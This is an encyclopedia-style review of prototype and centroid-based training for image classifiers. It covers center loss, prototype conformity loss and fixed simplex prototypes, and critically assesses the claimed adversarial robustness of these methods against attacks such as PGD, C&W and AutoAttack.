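# Training neural networks around class prototypes and centroids, and what it does for adversarial robustness

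## Background: class prototypes, feature space and adversarial attacks

Prototype-based training is a family of methods for training neural networks that classify inputs, usually images. These methods aim to make the network's internal representations of each class gather tightly around one point, the prototype of that class, and to keep the prototypes far apart. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed such training as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network mislabel them. The methods differ mainly in where the prototypes come from. The network may learn them along with its other parameters, the designer may fix them before training, or the training program may recompute them from the data during training.

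### The classifier and its last layer

A deep image classifier consists of a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, and a last layer, which turns that vector into one score per class. The vectors $\phi(x)$ are the outputs of the penultimate layer, and the space they lie in is called feature space. The last layer is usually linear, so the score (or logit) of class $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the class's weight vector and $b_k$ its offset. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

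For training, the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which practitioners treat as probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the weights of both parts to lower the average of this loss over the training images. The loss falls whenever the correct logit rises relative to the others. It has no term for the distance between two images of the same class in feature space, so the features of a class can form a long streak if they stay on the right side of every boundary. A classifier with prototypes $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ can drop the linear scores and use the nearest-prototype rule, which assigns $x$ to the class whose $\mu_k$ lies closest to $\phi(x)$. A 2020 paper showed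 that softmax is itself a kind of nearest-centroid rule.

### k-means, with and without labels

The oldest way to find such central points is k-means, a procedure for grouping unlabelled data. It starts from $k$ guessed centres and alternates two steps:

1. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
2. Move every centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances between points and their centres, so the procedure converges, though not always to the best grouping.

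In classification the labels already give the assignment. If the points stood still there would be nothing to iterate: one pass over the data would yield the mean of each class, its centroid. But with a neural network the points move, because $\phi$ changes during training. The same sum of squares then becomes something for the network to minimise,

$$\sum_i \lVert \phi(x_i) - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2,$$

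and the features travel toward the prototype as well as, or instead of, the prototype toward the features. On its own this objective has a useless solution. A network that sends every image to one single point scores a perfect zero. Any workable method therefore needs a second ingredient to keep the classes apart, such as the cross-entropy loss, a repulsion between prototypes, or prototypes that cannot move.

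### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

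Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a linear model. Take a score $w \cdot x$ over $n$ inputs, where the weights have average magnitude $m$, and shift every input by a small $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The score increases by $\epsilon m n$. For an image, the effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$.

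Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on what the attacker may do, and researchers call a statement of this a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The capability is usually a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest permitted size of the change $\delta$ in a stated norm:

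- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker may alter every pixel, each by at most $\epsilon$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An $\ell_2$ budget allows a large change in a few places or a small change in many.

The standard budgets on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. They differ in severity, since changing all 3,072 pixel values of an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length of about 1.74. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm and budget are also reported.

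A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence. A black-box attacker knows none of these and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be class probabilities or only the label. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. They concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but still defend their use, arguing that a network that fails under a small norm-bounded change will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

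### The attacks

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the same quantity that training computes with respect to the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of full size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that it reached nearly the same loss each time. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

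The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) looks for a small perturbation that causes misclassification, without a fixed limit on its size. It minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty, computed from the logits, that becomes zero once the wrong class has the highest logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced C&W to test defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and found that C&W succeeded against it every time.

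Two black-box attacks use no gradients. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel, choosing its position and colour by differential evolution, a search that keeps and recombines the best candidates from a population. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) could push 68% of CIFAR-10 test images into at least one wrong class. The attack tests a different weakness from attacks that spread a faint change over the whole image, and *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network may withstand one kind and fail against the other. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tries square-shaped changes at random positions and keeps the perturbation close to the maximum allowed size throughout.

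*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Three are white-box attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth is Square Attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it lowered the reported robustness of almost every published defence they tried.

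### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can fail for two reasons. Perhaps no adversarial example exists within the budget. Or the examples exist and the gradient does not lead to them, which is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Their list of warning signs has become standard:

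- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has strictly more to work with.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

These signs do not catch every case, so Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence after considering why the usual attacks might be failing against it.

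One cause of masking matters especially for prototype methods, and it sits in the softmax formula itself. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms in the gradient nearly vanish, and rounding can turn them into exact zeros. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 defence because almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work. If a classifier computes its logits from distances to prototypes, spreading the classes apart also enlarges the logits, so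 a prototype defence can look strong under PGD simply because its classes are far apart. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions avoids this problem by using a ratio of logit differences as its loss, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same constant.

### Adversarial training and its two costs

The defence with the best record is also the most direct. Adversarial training attacks the network while it trains and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels,

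$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For each batch of images, PGD approximates the inner maximum with the weights held still, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the images that PGD produced. Athalye and colleagues included this method among the nine defences they examined and found no sign of masked gradients.

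The first drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch on CIFAR-10. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the total, including the training step, is about eight times the computation of ordinary training. Replacing PGD with one FGSM step removes most of the extra work, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets the network overfitted to the FGSM examples and had no resistance to PGD. Later "fast" variants try to fix this, but *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still finds a significant trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in both fast and standard adversarial training.

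That trade-off is the second drawback. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the drop in clean accuracy across the field by comparing 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024, where possible, with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust accuracies in the table are against AutoAttack. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes.

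| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean gap, same or related architecture | Mean clean gap, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
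| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

The figures for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, are the least reliable, since only 10 of its 38 models had a baseline with exactly the same architecture. The size of the loss in clean accuracy also depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10 the loss has shrunk, but the most robust model in the set, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, was still 5.9 points of clean accuracy below the best ordinary classifier of any design.

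### What prototypes might offer

Prototype training would avoid both drawbacks if it worked as its proponents hope. It needs no attack during training, only an extra term in the loss or a different last layer, and compact, well-separated classes should improve clean accuracy or at least not reduce it. The argument for robustness is geometric. Suppose two prototypes lie a distance $D$ apart and the features of an image lie within $r$ of the correct one. By the triangle inequality, the features must move by at least $D/2 - r$ before the other prototype is nearer. Training that raises $D$ and lowers $r$ therefore forces the attacker to move the features further.

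The attacker's budget is measured in pixels, but $D/2 - r$ is a distance in feature space, and there was early reason to doubt that increasing distance in feature space also increases it in input space. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, ignored labels and attacked the features directly. They took a source image and a guide image from another class, and looked for a small change to the source that would bring its features as close as possible to those of the guide. No pixel value could move by more than 10 out of 255. They did this for more than 20,000 pairs at the penultimate layer of Caffenet, a standard network of the time. The altered image often became the guide's nearest neighbour in feature space, and only 8% of the altered images stayed as close to their own source as two images of the source's class typically are to each other.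 In a separate sample of 100 pairs, the network assigned the altered image to the guide's class 95% of the time and never to the source's. These results show that a change too small to notice can move an image's features across feature space into another class. Caffenet had ordinary training, however, so they leave open whether a network trained for compact classes would resist the attack better.

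The two distances are connected by the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) states as a theorem that if no movement of the features smaller than $\rho$ changes the decision, then no change to the input smaller than $\rho / L$ changes it either. Without a limit on $L$, a wide margin in feature space does not guarantee robustness to changes in the pixels. For example, multiplying every feature and prototype by ten makes the classes ten times further apart, but it also makes $L$ ten times larger, and every adversarial example still works.

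## 2016 to 2019: pulling features toward learned class prototypes

Center loss was developed for face recognition, not for defending against attacks. A face recogniser has to compare people who were absent from its training data, and it can't use its last layer to do this because that layer scores only the people in the training set. Instead, it compares two photographs by the distance between their features. Training with cross-entropy produces features that are poorly suited to this comparison. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed this in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, using a small network trained on MNIST. They gave its penultimate layer only two outputs so that they could plot the features directly. Straight lines easily separated the ten digits, but the features within each class still varied widely.

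### Center loss

Their remedy was to penalise the squared distance between each image's features and a centre for its class:

$$L_C = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \lVert \phi(x_i) - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2 .$$

This is the k-means objective with the labels as the assignment. To follow k-means exactly, the training program would have to run the whole training set through the network after every change to the weights and average the features of each class again. Wen and colleagues considered that impractical. Networks train on mini-batches, small samples of the data, so they updated the centres from the mini-batch as well. If it contains $n_k$ images of class $k$, then

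$$\Delta \mu_k = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = k} (\mu_k - \phi(x_i))}{1 + n_k}, \qquad \mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k - \alpha\, \Delta \mu_k ,$$

with a rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In other words, the centre moves a fraction $\alpha n_k/(1+n_k)$ of the way to the mean of its class in the mini-batch. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value they settled on, a single image moves its centre a quarter of the way, and a class with no images in the mini-batch keeps its centre where it was. The slow rate also limits the damage from a few mislabelled images.

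The network trains on cross-entropy plus $\lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the center loss $L_C$. Wen and colleagues warn that under center loss alone the features and the centers shrink to zero. Cross-entropy prevents that collapse, but it does not determine the overall scale of the features, because the last layer can produce the same logits from smaller features by using larger weights.

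With $\lambda = 0.003$ and about 700,000 training photographs of 17,189 people, center loss raised accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test of whether two photographs show the same person, from 97.37% to 99.28%. On a similar test with videos, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.9%. Contrastive loss, an older method that compares images in pairs, did slightly worse on both tests and took 22 hours to train instead of 14. By 2019, other researchers had applied center loss to image retrieval and speaker recognition. In *A Comprehensive Study on Center Loss for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out that the centres add parameters and that representing a class by a single point is a strong assumption. They therefore share parameters between the centres and the last layer's weights, and allow a centre to be a region.

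### Prototypes in place of the last layer

A center-loss network still classifies with its ordinary last layer, and a hand-written rule moves the centres. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, objected to both. They removed the last layer, classified by the nearest-prototype rule, and trained the prototypes by gradient descent together with the rest of the network. With one prototype per class, their main loss turns distances into probabilities:

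$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\gamma \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\gamma \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert^2}}, \qquad L = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the probability falls with distance. Their framework allows several prototypes per class, but on CIFAR-10 using two to five gave no improvement over one.

The change is smaller than it looks, because expanding the squares produces a term $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2$ in every exponent, which cancels from the fraction. That leaves logits of $2\gamma\, \mu_k \cdot \phi(x) - \gamma \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2$, which is a linear last layer whose offsets depend on its weights. Yang and colleagues point out that the boundaries between classes are still linear. Their plots of MNIST features show that this loss alone does not make the classes compact, so they added a "prototype loss", $\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2$ with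 a weight $\lambda$, which is center loss with trainable centres. The classes became more compact as they raised $\lambda$.

On MNIST, clean accuracy rose from 99.08% with softmax to 99.33% with both losses. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 0.13 to 0.54 points on each of the four networks tested.

Yang and colleagues use the word "robust" in their title and open by blaming the softmax layer for adversarial examples, but they did not test their network against any adversarial attacks. One of their tests was whether a network trained on MNIST could reject CIFAR-10 photographs as foreign. At a threshold that accepted about 99% of real digits, the softmax network rejected 25% of the photographs and the prototype network rejected 99.99%. In another test, they trained on only 5% of the MNIST training set, and accuracy was 96.4% with prototypes and 74.0% with softmax. These properties are useful, but they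 are little evidence of resistance to attacks. The network can reject a photograph of a frog because its features land far from every digit's prototype. An attacker can choose a perturbation that moves an image's features close to a wrong prototype, much as Sabour and colleagues had already done with guide images.

### Center loss under attack

Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018) ran the first direct test in this line of work in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*. They hypothesized that compact, well-separated classes leave fewer low-probability "pockets" between them for adversarial examples to occupy. They trained networks without adversarial examples, using either cross-entropy alone or cross-entropy plus center loss at $\lambda = 1$, and repeated each setting five times. The table gives average accuracy in percent, without and then with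 center loss. The networks are standard designs, except for a small fully connected one for MNIST.

| Dataset, network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W | One-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.9 → 98.0 | 48.2 → 68.7 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 4.8 | 95.3 → 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 93.4 → 92.4 | 71.9 → 69.6 | 8.5 → 27.6 | 9.0 → 47.1 | 77.4 → 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0 → 94.5 | 68.6 → 74.3 | 0.8 → 29.3 | 0.0 → 59.6 | 84.2 → 84.7 |
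| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 94.4 → 93.9 | 55.4 → 69.9 | 0.3 → 23.9 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 81.2 → 81.2 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 73.3 → 69.1 | 40.3 → 38.6 | 2.9 → 9.0 | 8.5 → 23.1 | 43.0 → 45.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1 → 76.9 | 38.5 → 43.4 | 0.3 → 5.2 | 0.0 → 17.5 | 58.0 → 56.2 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 75.9 → 73.8 | 26.4 → 32.1 | 0.1 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 57.1 → 51.4 |

On CIFAR-10, center loss raised accuracy under PGD by 19 to 28 points and lowered clean accuracy by about one point at most. There are several reasons to doubt that the PGD gains measure real robustness.

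Agarwal and colleagues give no perturbation budget for the CIFAR attacks, so nobody can compare the figures with other defences. C&W in its usual form has no fixed budget, yet it failed on 60% of images for one CIFAR-10 network and on almost none for another trained with the same loss on the same data. This looks more like the attack's search sometimes getting stuck than an effect of compact classes. On MNIST, the 20-point gain under single-step FGSM disappeared under PGD. The one-pixel attack, the only one in the table that uses no gradients, succeeded about as often with center loss as without it, and more often on two of the three CIFAR-100 networks. Gradient masking would produce large gains against gradient attacks and none against a gradient-free attack, but this evidence is only suggestive because the one-pixel attack is so different from the others.

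In their feature plots, the classes are much closer together in absolute terms with center loss than without it. The axes run from about −300 to 200 for the ordinary MNIST network and from −8 to 8 for the center-loss network. They do not discuss this difference in scale, and they read the plots as evidence that center loss moves the classes further apart. The gap between classes increased only relative to the spread within each class.

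Agarwal and colleagues also combined center loss with adversarial training, using the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against BIM was 4 to 6 points higher than with adversarial training alone, while clean accuracy was 1 to 2 points lower. There was no gain on MNIST, and on CIFAR-100 the DenseNet's robust accuracy fell from 44.5% to 35.9%, although they describe the gain as general. These comparisons use one network per setting.

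### Prototype conformity loss

Center loss pulls each class together and leaves it to cross-entropy to keep the classes apart. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, put the separation into the loss itself. With $k$ classes, the prototype conformity loss for one image is

$$L_{PC} = \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq y} \Big( \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_j \rVert + \lVert \mu_y - \mu_j \rVert \Big).$$

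The first term pulls the features toward the prototype of their own class. Inside the sum, one term pushes the features away from the prototypes of other classes, and the other pushes the prototypes away from each other. The prototypes are learned, and the network trains on this loss plus cross-entropy.

For fixed prototypes, the loss is lowest when the features sit exactly on $\mu_y$. The triangle inequality gives $\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_j \rVert \le \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert + \lVert \mu_y - \mu_j \rVert$ for every other class, so moving the features away from $\mu_y$ raises the attraction term at least as much as it lowers the repulsion term. At this minimum, the loss equals minus twice the average distance from $\mu_y$ to the other prototypes, which has no lower bound. Moving the prototypes apart always reduces it, as does multiplying every feature and prototype by a constant greater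 than one. Prototype conformity loss on its own therefore expands the feature space without limit, whereas center loss on its own shrinks it to a point.

A longer version of the work, by Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, prints the same loss with squared distances, and this changes its behaviour. The $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2$ in the attracting term cancels against the average of the repelling terms. The gradient with respect to the features becomes

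$$\frac{\partial L_{PC}}{\partial \phi(x)} = 2\Big( \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq y} \mu_j - \mu_y \Big),$$

which does not depend on $\phi(x)$ at all. The squared loss pushes the features away from the average of the other prototypes with constant force, past their own prototype and onward, so it does not make a class compact. The two papers give nearly identical results for the defence, which leaves it unclear which formula the tested networks used.

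Mustafa and colleagues also applied the loss at several depths. In their CIFAR-10 network, the 110-layer ResNet-110, they attached it after each of the last two large blocks of layers and at the penultimate layer. Each of these places had its own set of prototypes, and where needed, a small auxiliary branch turned the block's output into a shorter vector. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on cross-entropy alone and then for 300 on the joint loss. With the loss at the penultimate layer only, accuracy under PGD was 13.6%. Adding the last block raised it to 20.7%, and adding the block before that raised it to 27.2%, while clean accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 91.2%. Applied only at the first layer, the loss gave no protection and cut clean accuracy to 74.3%.

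The next table gives their main results in percent. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.03 on the CIFAR datasets, slightly under 8/255, and 0.3 on MNIST. These budgets do not apply to C&W, which measures perturbations in $\ell_2$. For the black-box column, they made PGD images against an ordinary network with a different architecture, VGG-19, and tested the defended network on them.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W | PGD, black-box |
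|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 90.8 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 29.1 |
| | Prototype conformity | 90.5 | 67.7 | 27.2 | 37.3 | 76.4 |
| | … with FGSM adversarial training | 91.3 | 75.8 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 84.5 |
| | … with PGD adversarial training | 91.9 | 74.9 | 46.7 | 51.8 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 72.7 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 30.7 |
| | Prototype conformity | 71.9 | 56.9 | 25.9 | 31.1 | 62.8 |
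| | … with FGSM adversarial training | 69.1 | 61.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 63.4 |
| | … with PGD adversarial training | 68.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 98.7 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 11.9 |
| | Prototype conformity | 99.5 | 31.1 | 19.9 | 29.1 | 69.5 |
| | … with FGSM adversarial training | 99.4 | 53.1 | 34.5 | 40.9 | 78.2 |
| | … with PGD adversarial training | 99.3 | 49.8 | 39.8 | 46.0 | 80.8 |

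Results on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) followed the same pattern.

The CIFAR-10 results look almost too good, because adversarial training raised clean accuracy by more than one point, whereas it had lowered it by eight points in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Weak attacks during training could explain the difference.

The comparison with Mądry and colleagues' defence is also less one-sided than the "large margin" Mustafa and colleagues describe. By their own figures for PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, prototype conformity loss alone did worse than Mądry's network, with 39.3% accuracy against 48.5%. Combining the loss with PGD adversarial training raised accuracy to 58.5%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.15, the longer paper gives 93.7% for Mądry's network and 80.2% for the combination.

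The longer paper also tested other distance-based losses at the same depths. On CIFAR-10, center loss reached only 6.9% accuracy under PGD, and its clean accuracy fell to 86.3%. Contrastive loss and triplet loss, which compare images in pairs or threes and push different classes apart, reached 24.5% and 25.5% under PGD, close to the 27.2% of prototype conformity loss. In these tests, most of the measured gain came from pushing classes apart. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-100, where prototype conformity loss reached 25.9% and triplet loss reached 9.1%.

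The method also took about seven times as long to train as cross-entropy, close to the factor of roughly eight for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. Mustafa and colleagues report 102.9 seconds per epoch for 300 epochs, compared with 25.9 seconds per epoch for 164 epochs with cross-entropy.

### Did the attacks work?

Mustafa and colleagues argued that their defence did not cause gradient masking, and it passed three of the standard checks: iterative attacks were stronger than single-step FGSM, white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They also ran an adaptive attack that had access to the prototypes and followed the gradient of the joint loss. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.7% to 44.8% for the network with PGD adversarial training, and barely changed it for the network without.

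These checks were reasonable for 2019, but the attacks they used were not strong. All the black-box attacks transferred images from other networks. Such attacks rely on another network's gradients, so their failure to beat a white-box attack is little evidence that the white-box attack is effective. A search that queried the defended network directly would have been more informative.

PGD ran for ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ from a random starting point. These steps move a pixel by at most $\epsilon$ in total, so one that starts at an edge of the budget can get back to its original value but can't reach the other edge. The longer paper gives the step size as $\epsilon/4$, with the same results.

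The C&W figures depended heavily on $c$, the weight the attack gives to misclassification relative to perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, the network without adversarial training had 84.3% accuracy at $c = 0.001$ and 41.1% at $c = 0.1$, so a larger value would probably have lowered accuracy further. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested a CIFAR-10 model of this defence with AutoAttack and found less than 1% robust accuracy.

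### The polytope argument

Mustafa and colleagues supported their loss with a geometric argument as well as experiments. For an image $x$, they consider the features of every image that an attacker could make from it:

$$P_\epsilon(x) = \{\phi(x + \delta) : \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon\}.$$

They call this set the adversarial polytope of $x$, though they acknowledge that it need not be convex. If the polytopes of two images from different classes overlap, an attacker can reach the same feature vector from both, and any classifier that uses these features must misclassify one of them. Their first proposition is that reducing the overlap reduces the attacker's success. Their second uses $R$, the greatest distance from the centre of a polytope to its outer boundary. They claim that if the closest two samples of different classes are more than $2R$ apart, their polytopes cannot overlap and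 the decision boundary is guaranteed to be robust within the perturbation budget.

Even if $R$ were known, separate polytopes would show only that a boundary between the classes could exist. The trained classifier would still have to draw its boundary there. Under the nearest-prototype rule, each polytope has to stay inside its own class's region, which is certain only when the attack moves the features by less than the triangle-inequality margin $D/2 - r$.

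The larger problem is that the argument takes $R$ as given. Mustafa and colleagues neither measure nor bound it, and nothing in the loss keeps it small. A Lipschitz constant $L$ would bound $R$ by $L\epsilon$, but without adversarial training $L_{PC}$ uses only the features of clean images, so minimizing it doesn't constrain the features of $x + \delta$. Adversarial training helps limit $R$ because the loss then also pulls the features of attacked images toward their class prototypes, but only for the perturbations that the training attack finds.

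The network can also lower the loss by scaling up the feature space, but $R$ then grows as fast as the margin between classes, so the condition is no closer to holding. Scaling up can also enlarge the logits and so mask gradients.

The published results show that the guarantee did not apply at the budgets tested. Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network classified 90.5% of clean images correctly, but only 27.2% under PGD. Even a short attack therefore moved the features of about 63% of the images out of the correct region.

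Later experiments by Khan and colleagues suggest that separating the classes can itself make a network stretch small input changes further. They added a penalty to cross-entropy that applies whenever Gaussian noise on an image moves its features too far. On MNIST, the penalty rose for the first 5 to 10 epochs before it fell. They attribute the rise to the network expanding feature space to separate the classes, which makes it more sensitive to small changes. They then fitted learned prototypes to the finished features. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.20, PGD reduced the prototype classifier's accuracy to almost zero when the network had trained without the penalty, and to about 53% when it had trained with it. This evidence is indirect because their networks did not use prototype conformity loss, but it separates the effect of the prototypes from that of limiting the stretching. Fixing the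 prototypes before training, which other researchers were trying in the same years, stops them from drifting apart without limit, but it does not bound $R$ either.

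## 2018 to 2020: fixing the class prototypes before training

Used alone, center loss shrinks the features to a single point, and prototype conformity loss spreads them apart without limit. Choosing the prototypes before training and keeping them fixed can prevent both. The network can then lower a distance loss only by moving the features, and sending every image to one point no longer gives a loss of zero, because one point cannot be at every prototype.

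Fixed prototypes also save computation. As Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek point out in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (2019), a prototype that is the mean of its class's features shifts with every update to the network, so the training program has to keep re-estimating it. And a designer can place fixed prototypes as far apart as possible.

### The simplex arrangement

Suppose there are $K$ prototypes and each has length $r$, so that they all lie on a sphere of radius $r$. Multiplying out the squares gives

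$$\sum_{i,j} \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 = 2K \sum_i \lVert \mu_i \rVert^2 - 2\,\Big\lVert \sum_i \mu_i \Big\rVert^2 \le 2K^2 r^2 .$$

The sum on the left runs over $K(K-1)$ pairs of different prototypes, so their average squared distance is at most $2r^2K/(K-1)$. The smallest squared distance cannot exceed this average, so the closest two prototypes are at most $r\sqrt{2K/(K-1)}$ apart. They reach this limit only if all the distances are equal and the prototypes sum to zero. The points then form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) proved this bound and based a defence on it in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*.

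Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, start their construction with the $K$ one-hot vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Subtracting their mean from each one leaves the distances unchanged but shortens every vector from length 1 to $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$. Rescaling the vectors to length $r$ then brings the distances to exactly the limit above.

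The $K$ coordinates of each of these vectors sum to zero, so the points fit into $K-1$ dimensions. *Calibrated simplex-mapping classification* (2021) notes that any $K-1$ of them are linearly independent, so they do not fit into fewer. Pang, Du and Zhu's algorithm fills in the coordinates one at a time so that every pair of unit vectors has inner product $-1/(K-1)$. For three classes it gives $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which it then multiplies by $r$.

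| Classes | Distance between prototypes | Angle between prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00$r$ | 180° |
| 3 | 1.73$r$ | 120° |
| 4 | 1.63$r$ | 109.5° |
| 10 | 1.49$r$ | 96.4° |
| 100 | 1.42$r$ | 90.6° |

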